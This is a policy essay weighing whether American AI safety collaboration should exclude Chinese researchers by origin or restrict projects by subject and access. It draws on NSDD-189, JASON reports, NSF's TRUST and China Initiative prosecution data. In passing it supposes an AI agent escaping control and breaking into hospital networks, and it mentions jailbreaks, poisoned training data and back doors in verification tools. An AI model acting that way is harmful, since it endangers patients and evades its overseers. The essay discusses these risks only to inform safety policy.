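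The lag determines how much time there is to spread a remedy. Suppose an American company discovers in January that its new model can break into hospital networks. At the average lag, a Chinese company would have a comparable model in August and might publish its weights. American researchers would have about seven months to develop a remedy and persuade the Chinese company to use it. With a lag of five years, they could finish the work alone and publish it, and hospitals could repair their networks long before a Chinese model could break into them. A long lag would weaken the case for joint work but not remove it, because a model can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

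A short lag also makes cooperation harder to arrange. McGuire thinks close competition complicates any talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Governments may therefore be most willing to cooperate when one country has a large lead, even though cooperation is less necessary then.

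### Permissive Action Links

Governments have shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. These locks prevent people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, usually by requiring a code. A lock on a Soviet warhead also protected Americans, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities.

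The United States explained how such a lock worked but withheld sensitive information about the weapons it was fitted to. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing that information. Later locks were more complex and more closely integrated with the warhead, so explaining them would have revealed more. In the 1990s American officials reportedly declined to share the technology with China, partly for this reason.

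The case strongly supports the third premise, since the Americans could benefit from the lock only if the Soviets installed it. It gives much weaker support to the fourth, because American officials passed on an idea that Soviet engineers were free to use or ignore, and they didn't have to admit any of those engineers to an American weapons laboratory. It is also unclear how much the American design influenced the locks the Soviets built. A supporter of exclusion could therefore accept this account and conclude that American companies should publish their safety methods but keep Chinese researchers out of their offices.

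AI safety methods are also a harder case than nuclear locks, because some of them make a model more capable as well as safer, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

### Do companies adopt what their own staff helped develop?

Companies will copy a useful method no matter who invented it. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's Beijing research lab introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and developers around the world adopted them from the published paper. But a safety method that delays a release or turns away paying customers has less commercial appeal, so it may need someone inside the company who understands it and will argue for it. A researcher who helped design the method is well placed to do so.

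Participation matters most for verification, or checking another party's claims about its AI systems, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. A Chinese company would have good reason to suspect that an American monitoring device contained a back door, and an American company would suspect the same of a Chinese device. Bucknall and colleagues argue that developing such tools together could make both sides trust them more and be more likely to use them. They acknowledge that a partner could hide a back door during joint development, and suggest working in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

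The fourth premise gets some support, at the level of a country, from the history of China's AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network China launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese experts who took part in international discussions. Some signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year the United Kingdom invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the British and American governments announced their own safety institutes. The Chinese experts then pressed for a similar institute in China.

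These experts learned of an idea abroad and got their government to back a version of it. However, Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA's international work had not yet led to substantial safety policy in China, particularly on rigorous testing of the country's most advanced models. The example also concerns academics and former officials more than company researchers, so it is only indirect evidence about companies.

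### Who already works together

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. They also find that China supplies the most foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. The annual figures behind that finding leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they predate the disputes over NeurIPS and the NSF. They also count a paper once for each foreign country represented among its authors, so a paper by American, Chinese and British researchers is counted twice.

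The figures are broken down by country, so they do not show how many of the Chinese co-authors worked for companies. This matters because writing a paper with a Tsinghua professor does little to get a safety method used at DeepSeek. The figures show that American safety researchers often find Chinese colleagues worth working with, but they do not show that safety depends on these collaborations.

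Four organisations bring safety researchers together in a more formal way, and Chinese companies have little part in any of them.

| Body | Who takes part | Chinese participation | Published bar on Chinese members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Individual scientists and policy experts | Strong, including one of the main conveners | No |
| CnAISDA | Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies | All members | No |
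| International network of AI safety institutes | Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union at its founding | None at its founding | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six American AI companies in March 2025 | None | No |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings where Chinese and Western experts draft joint statements about catastrophic risks. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, is one of the main conveners.

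CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under China's industry ministry. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List. An American institute could therefore talk to CnAISDA freely but might need a licence to send the academy unpublished testing software.

The international network of safety institutes began in November 2024 with members including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. China was not a member, partly because it had no national safety institute at the time.

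The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and that Amazon and Meta joined later. Under its original criteria, members had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint work. The criteria did not mention nationality, headquarters or ownership.

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about three kinds of risk, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. These are vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, such as attempts by outsiders to gain access to a model or manipulate it; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or acting autonomously in harmful ways. Sharing is voluntary and limited to member companies, as the Forum's *FMF Announces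 First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains.

A researcher at DeepSeek therefore receives none of these warnings. But researchers at xAI and the French company Mistral did not receive them either, because neither company was a member when the six companies signed. DeepSeek's absence would be exclusion by origin if the members had refused its application because it is Chinese, or if it had not applied because it knew they would refuse for that reason. Outsiders don't know whether DeepSeek applied, so they cannot tell whether it was excluded by origin.

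Anthropic, by contrast, has a written rule that excludes companies based on their ownership. A critic who wants Alibaba admitted should therefore ask Anthropic to change its rule, whereas the Forum could in principle admit Alibaba under its 2023 criteria. The Forum's members might still refuse, and for some unpublished technical information they would have to check whether export controls apply.

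### What Chinese companies have promised

Including Chinese companies' researchers would achieve little unless the companies had some interest in safety, and several have at least made public commitments. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, along with leading Western developers. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu missed that deadline.

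In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of voluntary commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, helped to organise them. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, set up safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed framework with thresholds for several severe risks. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute, so the framework does not bind any of those companies.

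These promises are hard to check. Singer and colleagues note that several Chinese institutions test models for dangerous abilities, such as advising on chemical weapons, but that the quality and nature of the tests are sometimes unclear. "Safety" can also mean something different in China, where the 2023 rules on generative AI require safety assessments that focus mainly on politically sensitive content. A company could pass by making its chatbot avoid certain subjects, without testing whether the model helps people break into computers.

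Peer review by outside researchers has led at least one Chinese company to disclose more about safety, though the example is a single paper. When DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, the journal's news team reported that the company had added information about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments. A rule like the one NeurIPS first published in March 2026 would have prevented such an exchange with any company it covered.

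### The US-China AI dialogue

Governments could also try to manage shared risks without company researchers. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The current dialogue began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, both governments said they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it "AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

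Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reports. A report from Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date for the next round of talks. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for joint work on AI safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how it would put this into practice or check the other's compliance.

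In December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it may suffer if those talks fail. The current truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

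An incident channel would also depend on companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree which incidents to tell each other about. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, also wants the two sides to align their definitions of an AI accident. When an agent escapes control, the company's engineers will usually know first and best understand what went wrong, so researchers from both countries' companies could help officials write definitions that their colleagues can apply.

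### Reputation and intelligence gathering

Sceptics suspect that China joins safety discussions to improve its image or to learn what American companies are doing. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. They also note that one member organisation does work for the military industry.

A government that supports safety work to improve its image can still end up with safer AI. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA to matter mostly by giving its experts more influence, and several of those experts have warned about catastrophic risks for years. But this justifies patience only if something eventually changes. American partners could ask for results that are harder to produce than a speech, such as published tests of a Chinese company's latest model, and end the arrangement if none appear.

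The worry about intelligence gathering is well founded. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards on what they did and whom they met. An American who talks to such a visitor should assume that Chinese officials will hear about the conversation.

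Even under that assumption, researchers would have plenty to discuss. The Open Skies Treaty let rival countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. AI researchers could similarly agree in advance on which results and test methods to discuss. A meeting about how to define an AI incident would reveal very little about how to build a better model. Americans would also learn about their visitors' companies, including whether anyone there has the authority to delay a dangerous release.

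### Researchers who cannot travel or speak freely

China reportedly requires leading AI researchers at private firms to get permission before leaving the country. As a result, the people whom the shared-risk argument gives the most reason to include are among the hardest to bring to meetings abroad. Those who do get permission may have been chosen because officials trust them not to say anything embarrassing.

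Chinese experts can nevertheless be frank about AI risk in general. Singer and colleagues quote Yao warning at a major AI conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Others are free to disagree with American companies. Free Press Journal reports that at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a government adviser on AI, rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development, while Gong called for mandatory incident reporting. An Alibaba engineer would probably take a much greater risk by telling foreigners that her company had released a model it knew to be unsafe.

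Joint projects should therefore not depend on Chinese researchers to act as whistleblowers. These researchers can still review test designs, run agreed tests on their companies' models, and take part by video or at meetings in China, though foreigners who travel there face legal risks of their own. The exit controls make company researchers less useful as partners, but they are a poor reason for an American ban. A ban would also exclude researchers who have permission to travel and those outside China whom the controls do not affect, such as the French engineer at Huawei in Paris and the American at a Chinese company's California office. Either of them could explain a safety method to colleagues at headquarters.

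### Whether published papers are enough

Supporters of exclusion can argue that open publication already provides most of the benefit of collaboration. DeepSeek's engineers can read Anthropic's safety papers without meeting anyone from Anthropic, and Americans can download the weights of many Chinese models and test them without asking permission. The example of Permissive Action Links also supports this view, since the United States shared an idea without forming a partnership.

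This objection is largely right about finished methods. A safety technique that works, costs little and comes with clear instructions will probably spread by itself. Companies that want to protect people from rival models should therefore publish such techniques, whatever they decide about collaboration.

Publication works less well for problems that are urgent or that nobody has solved yet. The members of the Frontier Model Forum can read each other's papers, but they still created a private arrangement to share vulnerabilities and threats, evidently because they thought papers were too slow or too public for some warnings. The same reasoning applies to a warning that Alibaba needs, but the information would then be much more sensitive. Going beyond publication is therefore often most useful where the compulsion argument is strongest.

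If a Chinese company's agent breaks into an American hospital, the hospital's engineers need to know what the agent was trying to do and how to stop it. The company could tell them without receiving any American secrets, but a paper published six months later would come too late. To share this information in time, the company's engineers and their American counterparts would need to agree beforehand on whom to contact and what to report.

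## The case for restricting by subject and access instead of origin

People who want to restrict collaboration by subject and access think an organisation should first decide what a project would share, and ask who the partner is only if the material is sensitive. Subject means what the research is about, and access means what each partner sees or uses during the project, such as unpublished code, computing power or an unreleased model. They would let a Chinese company warn an American hospital about a runaway agent, but would keep the company's engineers away from American model weights.

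### NSDD-189

American policy on university research has followed a version of this view since the Cold War. On 21 September 1985, President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which was meant to keep technology from the Soviet bloc without stifling American science. Its text, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), cites a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication.

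Under the directive, a federal agency decides before awarding a grant whether national security requires it to classify the work. Researchers may carry out and report unclassified work without restriction, except where a statute provides otherwise. A grant officer who applied only this directive to a study of why image classifiers fail would not ask where the co-authors worked. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and the Defense Department did so in 2010.

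Nationality still matters for classified work, because the government gives security clearances almost exclusively to US citizens. The directive's exception for statutes also allows export controls and laws such as the Wolf Amendment. An early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole for new controls. Even so, NSF's planned ban on listed partners seems hard to reconcile with the directive unless a statute authorises it, since the ban restricts how researchers conduct unclassified work.

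The directive is less useful for AI companies because it covers only federally funded research at universities and laboratories. It does not cover Anthropic's private work on its own models, so it gives no guidance on elicitation techniques or unreleased models.

### JASON's objection to fencing off whole fields

In 2019 NSF asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether some areas of fundamental research needed tighter control. JASON concluded in *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) that control beyond NSDD-189 was neither feasible nor desirable. Its first example was AI, which is so much a part of biology, chemistry, engineering and social science that nobody could define where it begins and ends. Fields also change quickly, and restrictions would reduce the number of people able to work in them.

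JASON also advised against protecting more areas of university research by labeling them "controlled unclassified information", the government's term for material that is sensitive but not secret. The label already had 125 categories, including one for surveys of pesticide producers. JASON preferred to classify narrowly defined areas and leave the rest open.

This advice counts against restricting "AI" as a whole subject and suggests that organisations should judge individual projects. JASON proposed questions for researchers to answer before starting work with a foreign partner, including who is paying, what each side will contribute, whether anyone wants part of the arrangement kept quiet, who controls publication and how a participant can leave. A similar list for universities, based on one from MIT, also includes the risk of not engaging, which an official applying a ban has no reason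 to consider.

The group reviewed classified and public evidence about China and found problems with openness, reciprocity and undisclosed commitments, but most of its remedies applied to every country. For example, it wanted universities and NSF to treat a hidden foreign appointment much as they treat fabricated data.

JASON also thought its remedies would do little damage if the intelligence agencies had overstated the threat, because honest disclosure and clear agreements are useful anyway. A ban on partners from one country would do more damage in that case, because it would needlessly stop useful research.

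### TRUST and graded openness

NSF announced a review process called TRUST (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency) in June 2024. It was a response to a later JASON report, according to Nextgov's *NSF to issue framework addressing national security implications of sensitive research* (2024). TRUST is a decision tree with three branches. According to Stony Brook University's *NSF RiskMatrix*, reviewers consider researchers' current appointments and positions, any failure to disclose them or meet other requirements, and any foreseeable national security concerns the project raises.

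Only the check for national security concerns addresses the subject of the research. The check on appointments could count a post at a Chinese university against a researcher, so TRUST combines a subject test with individual assessment. But it examines ties the researcher has formed herself rather than her nationality.

*Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) is a brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. It proposes rating each research field green, yellow or red according to what kind of harm could result, how likely it is and how severe it would be. A field is green if all three risks are low, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two or more are high or if the consequences alone would be catastrophic.

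Climate science and pure mathematics are green, so anyone may collaborate on them. Defensive cybersecurity is yellow, and hypersonic weapons are red. AI as a whole is provisionally red, though Wagner and Simon suggest that expert panels might move theoretical machine learning and language processing to yellow or green. Until then, a shared form for reporting AI accidents would be red, as would software for choosing military targets. JASON's objection to drawing lines around broad fields applies to this classification of AI.

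A move to yellow might not help a Chinese researcher either. For many yellow subjects, Wagner and Simon would allow collaboration only with allies, such as the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). Their scheme therefore brings back exclusion by country in its middle category, although they wrote it to reduce blanket suspicion of work with China. But they also recommend case-by-case scrutiny for some yellow subjects and would let researchers petition to work with the world leaders in a field, including Chinese ones. They call the classification a "working hypothesis" and compiled its detailed table with help from the AI model Claude, so the colours of particular fields are best read as suggestions.

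### Four risks in four areas of safety work

Bucknall and colleagues avoid the problem of broad fields by examining specific areas within AI safety. They consider four risks of cooperating with a rival. Cooperation could make AI systems more capable everywhere, which is a drawback for a country that wants those gains for itself. It could help the rival in particular to catch up. It could expose secrets outside AI, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers study to estimate the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Or it could let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by planting a back door in shared software.

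They rate each risk for four areas of work: verification, protocols (agreed procedures and definitions), infrastructure (shared computers and software) and evaluations.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances a rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | It confirms existing claims, but hardware checks may reveal technical details or hide a back door |
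| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Partners write down what both already know, and nobody handles a model |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Shared computers and code have many uses, and partners could misuse them or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Tests may contain elicitation techniques or weapons knowledge, and joint testing may give access to models |

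Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation, but they do not advise against cooperating in the other two. None of their ratings is above moderate.

The ratings don't show the large differences within each area. A test for biased answers and a test of knowledge about nerve agents are both evaluations, but only the second could help someone build a weapon. Among infrastructure projects, the British AI safety institute's testing software, Inspect, contains no national secrets, while a shared cluster of chips could be used to train a dangerous model. Even protocols can be sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for protecting model weights, but warn that partners must not reveal weaknesses in their existing defences.

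Their paper relies on argument and does not count how often past joint projects leaked anything useful. They also leave the benefits of cooperation in each area to later research, so a risk rating of "minimal" does not mean that a project is worth doing. For example, a verification method that no company would adopt may be safe but useless, while a warning about an attack in progress carries more risk but could be far more valuable.

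### Three proposals from a listed company

Suppose a researcher at a Chinese company on the Entity List proposes three projects to an American non-profit: a method for verifying how much computing power a company used to train a model, a shared format for reporting AI incidents, and tests of models' knowledge of dangerous pathogens. An exclusion based on her employer would rule out all three, as would NSF's planned ban if NSF were paying. If the non-profit judges the projects by subject and access instead, it should accept the first two, with conditions, and refuse the pathogen tests.

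The verification method would check a claim without revealing how a company built its model. Take a company that claims to have used 1,000 chips for 30 days, with each chip capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the most computing it could have done is:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

If an international agreement set a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the company would be well within it. To check this, an inspector would have to confirm the number and type of chips and how long they ran, but would not need to see the training data or the model's design. Bucknall and colleagues think this kind of work is unlikely to make anyone's models more capable.

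The difficulty is showing that the company had no other chips, which may require visits to data centres, where inspectors could learn about the hardware and the security systems. During the research, however, neither partner has to open a real data centre, because each can train small models on its own computers and try to catch the other in a false claim. Neither needs access to the other's network or to the weights of a commercial model. They should publish all the code and pay outsiders to look for back doors. Open publication also keeps most of the work exempt from export controls. If part of the project comes to depend on unpublished details of American chips, the non-profit should drop that part.

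The incident format is the easiest to accept. It would be a blank form with fields for when an incident began, what the system did, who was harmed and whether the system is still running. Existing databases rely on news reports, according to Bucknall and colleagues, so these databases miss incidents that never became public. A common definition would let countries compare their records.

The main risk with a shared form is political, because governments and companies often use standards to promote their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Chinese firms that pushed telecommunications standards that favoured them, though they consider such misuse the exception. The partners can guard against it by publishing their drafts for comment. They should also test the form on invented incidents, because a completed report about an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. Their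 agreement would cover only the blank form, and they would decide later whether to exchange real reports.

The non-profit should refuse to write the pathogen tests with her. Writing good questions requires specialist knowledge that could itself be dangerous, and the elicitation techniques used with them could make a model more useful to a poisoner. A malicious developer could also use the scores to check whether its model was getting better at the task. On Wagner and Simon's criteria, the possible consequences are enough to make the work red, however unlikely they are.

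The two sides could still study how to make tests reliable. A common problem is that a model may have seen the questions in training, which inflates its score. The two sides could develop ways to detect this using school chemistry questions, then each apply the method to its own secret tests. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. If these work well enough, each side might one day run its tests on the other's model without sharing the questions or receiving the weights.

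To apply the subject rule fairly, the non-profit would also have to refuse by default to share pathogen questions with a French start-up or an American university. Some biosecurity specialists do need to see the questions, so somebody has to decide which ones. The Chinese state's power over companies under its control may be a good reason not to choose this researcher. Her employer therefore still matters under a subject rule, but only for one of her three proposals.

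### Safety work that makes models more capable

Critics of this approach point out that nobody can reliably separate safety research from research that makes AI more powerful. Safety research can make AI systems more capable as a side effect, which is called a capability externality. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

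The objection is sound, but it applies to the research no matter who does it. OpenAI published the method, so a ban on Chinese co-authors would not have kept it from Chinese companies. Bucknall and colleagues add that if a safety project could lead to dangerous capabilities, that may be a reason not to pursue it even without a partner. Joint work carries an extra risk, because a partner may learn practical tricks that never appear in the paper. But that risk is small for some projects, such as a reporting form, and larger for others, such as a new training method.

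Restricting by subject still has a weakness, because it requires predicting what research will produce. JASON warned that past research is a poor guide to where a fast-moving field will go, and the partners in a verification project might accidentally discover a faster way to train models. They can plan for this by reviewing the project at fixed points, as NSDD-189 requires agencies to review their grants. If a review identified such a discovery, the American partner could stop sharing, but it could not take back what the other side had already learned.

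### Bias and missing facts

Reviewers who judge case by case can also still discriminate by origin. One of JASON's questions for researchers is whether anything about an engagement "seems unusual". A reviewer who finds Chinese partners unusual could reject them all without admitting why. People can at least see a published ban and challenge it.

In its memo on TRUST, NSF promised to protect fairness and due process and to avoid curtailing beneficial work through excessive caution, but that promise is not evidence that reviewers did so. A better protection is to have one person judge the material's sensitivity from a description without names or employers, and another check the partner and the law afterwards. A large funder could also compare its decisions on similar proposals from different countries. Wagner and Simon's proposed register of yellow projects would help with this only if it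 included rejected proposals. A small non-profit sees too few cases to find a pattern, so it would have to rely on the written reasons and second review that any fair exclusion needs.

Reviewers often lack the facts to judge a partner, too. JASON found that university and government officials had no shared understanding of the scale of the foreign influence problem. When academics asked intelligence agencies for evidence, the agencies often told them it was classified. Researchers can also hide their ties. JASON cited a co-authorship study that searched for undisclosed connections and found 188 scholars in the United States with links to foreign military institutions. A reviewer who relied on application forms could miss such people.

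For many projects this ignorance does little harm. The blank incident form would be safe to share even with a spy, so the non-profit doesn't need to investigate the researcher before working on it with her. It does need to know what the project would reveal, which its technical staff can usually judge. It should refuse a project if a leak would be disastrous and nobody can check the partner. Technical staff may still miss something that matters to an intelligence service for reasons only the government knows. Wagner and Simon would therefore invite officials to inform the bodies that set the categories, but would not let the officials make the decisions.

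### NSF's change of course

NSF seems to have lost confidence in this approach. MeriTalk's *New NSF Framework to Assess R&D Proposals for National Security Risks* quotes NSF's research security chief, Rebecca Keiser, who called TRUST at its launch a step in "pivoting from a compliance culture to a research security culture". Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* reports that two years later NSF announced its ban on listed partners and called its current policies insufficient. Much of that ban will be compliance work for universities, which will have to check lists and sign certificates.

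NSF's judgement deserves some weight, since the agency ran the reviews and may have seen evidence that it cannot publish. But it had had little time to learn from TRUST. MeriTalk reported that the pilot would begin in fiscal year 2025 with proposals in quantum science, so NSF could learn little from it about how the process would work for AI safety. JASON had not changed its advice either, as its later study for NSF reaffirmed the 2019 findings as "still entirely relevant", according to slides published by COGR, an association of research institutions.

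NSF's conclusion also concerned listed organisations, so it does not support excluding an engineer at an unlisted start-up in Hangzhou. Weaknesses in the old policies do not show that a ban on every subject was the right remedy either. NSF could have kept listed companies out of projects on pathogens or chip design while still letting their researchers help write a reporting form.

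## Does a researcher's origin or employer predict a security risk?

NSF's ban is based on the assumption that people at listed organisations are more likely than others to pass on what they learn. To test an assumption like this, an organiser would need to know how often researchers in the group disclose something harmful, how often other researchers do, and how much of the total harm comes through research collaborations. If both groups leak equally often, a researcher's origin doesn't help the organiser predict a leak, however alarming individual cases are. If employees and hackers are responsible for most technology theft, excluding research partners protects little even when their group leaks more than others.

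Nobody has published figures on this for AI safety research. The available evidence is American prosecutions, a few proven thefts from AI companies, and accusations in 2026 that Chinese companies copied American models.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and trade secret theft. It never published a full list of cases, so journalists at MIT Technology Review built their own database. In December 2021 they counted 77 cases and 148 defendants, of whom 130, or 88 percent, were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. Forty defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, often on lesser charges.

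Many of the other cases concerned paperwork. *How U.S.-China Tensions Have Hurt American Science* (Mazzocco and Mei, 2022) lists wire fraud, tax violations and failure to disclose Chinese funding among the charges. The best-known defendant, the MIT engineer Gang Chen, was charged over his grant applications, but a court dismissed all the charges in January 2022 (Yu, 2024, *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*). *The Trap of Securitizing Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the programme produced few charges or convictions related to national security, and notes that it also led to allegations of animal smuggling.

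The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, ran a parallel investigation. Between 2018 and 2020 it contacted 87 institutions about 189 scientists, at least 54 of whom reportedly lost their jobs. Mazzocco and Mei say the investigation found omissions in grant reports. A scientist who hides a Chinese salary from her funder has deceived it, and may have a reason to favour her other employer. But the omission doesn't show that she passed on anything harmful, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often leaks happen.

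The government had a serious defence of the programme. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, reviewed it and concluded that genuine security concerns had driven its cases. He ended it in February 2022 because grouping the cases under one country's name had helped give the impression that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. The low number of convictions is partly misleading, because 71 of the 95 defendants whose cases were still open in the magazine's count were in an unknown location or beyond extradition, so no jury had heard the evidence against them. Some cases were real espionage. In November 2021, a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology.

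Even if all 130 defendants of Chinese heritage were guilty, they would be a tiny part of the group under suspicion. American universities had about 370,000 students from China in 2019, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Not all the defendants were among those students, but if they had been, they would have made up about one in 2,800. The true rate of wrongdoing could be higher, since investigators miss some offenders, but it can't be calculated from the share of defendants who are Chinese.

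### Kim's studies of the Economic Espionage Act

*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), by the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim, covers a longer period, with 136 cases and 187 defendants under the act from 1997 to 2015. Court records do not generally give a defendant's race, so Kim classified people by their names. Up to 2009, 17 percent of defendants had Chinese names. After that, 52 percent did, while the share of other Asian defendants stayed at 9 percent.

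Kim and the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, extended the work in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021). The study covered 190 cases and 276 defendants between 1996 and 2020, according to Lew's *US espionage prosecutions ‘discriminatory’ against Chinese and Asian defendants*. Boing Boing's *Chinese-Americans are more likely to be charged with espionage* (2021) gives the conviction rates as 89 percent for defendants with Western names and 74 percent for those with Asian names. Defendants with Asian names were therefore more than twice as likely not to be convicted (26 percent against 11 percent).

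The Committee of 100 (2021) concluded that one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage may have been falsely accused. That is possible, but a failed prosecution does not prove innocence. Prosecutors may drop a case because the evidence is secret or a witness will not travel.

The 2021 study also found that just under half of all defendants allegedly stole secrets to benefit China. MIT Technology Review called this far lower than the figures officials had used to justify the China Initiative. The Justice Department's website had put the share at about 80 percent, but only for economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. For ordinary trade secret theft, it claimed some link to China in about 60 percent of cases. Just under half is still a very large share for one foreign country, so Kim's work does not show that Chinese theft is imaginary.

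### Why prosecutions cannot settle the matter

A person is prosecuted only if somebody suspects, investigates and charges them. The number of defendants from a group therefore depends on both how often its members offend and how closely the authorities watch them, which can make the figures very misleading. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 researchers have Chinese names and 90,000 do not.

| | Equal offending, unequal attention | Unequal offending, equal attention |
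|---|---|---|
| Offenders with Chinese names | 10 (1 in 1,000) | 100 (1 in 100) |
| Share of them charged | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| Other offenders | 90 (1 in 1,000) | 90 (1 in 1,000) |
| Share of them charged | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Defendants with Chinese names | 5 of 9.5, or 53 percent | 5 of 9.5, or 53 percent |

Counting defendants can't show whether people with Chinese names are more likely to offend. Both columns give almost exactly the share that Kim found after 2009, but people with Chinese names are no more likely to offend than anyone else in one column and ten times as likely in the other.

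If prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everyone, their conviction rates should be about the same for each group. A lower rate for Asian defendants therefore suggests that prosecutors charged some of them on weaker evidence. Gorski and Toomey (2021), two civil-liberties lawyers, describe an extreme case from 2015, in which the government wrongly accused Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese American physicist, of sharing information about a sensitive device called a pocket heater.

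The gap in Kim's data is a good reason to suspect bias, but not proof of it. Prosecutors might charge everyone whose conviction seems more likely than not, and still win less often against one group because more of its cases are borderline. Cases that involve a foreign government may also be harder to prove.

Public lists of cases make the evidence look stronger than it is. Wu (2021) found that the Justice Department's online account of the China Initiative left out every case that had ended in acquittal or dismissal, as well as Gang Chen's case, which was still open at the time. The Committee of 100 reports that the department was also much more likely to publicise alleged spying by people with Asian names. An organiser who judges the risk from press releases will therefore overestimate it.

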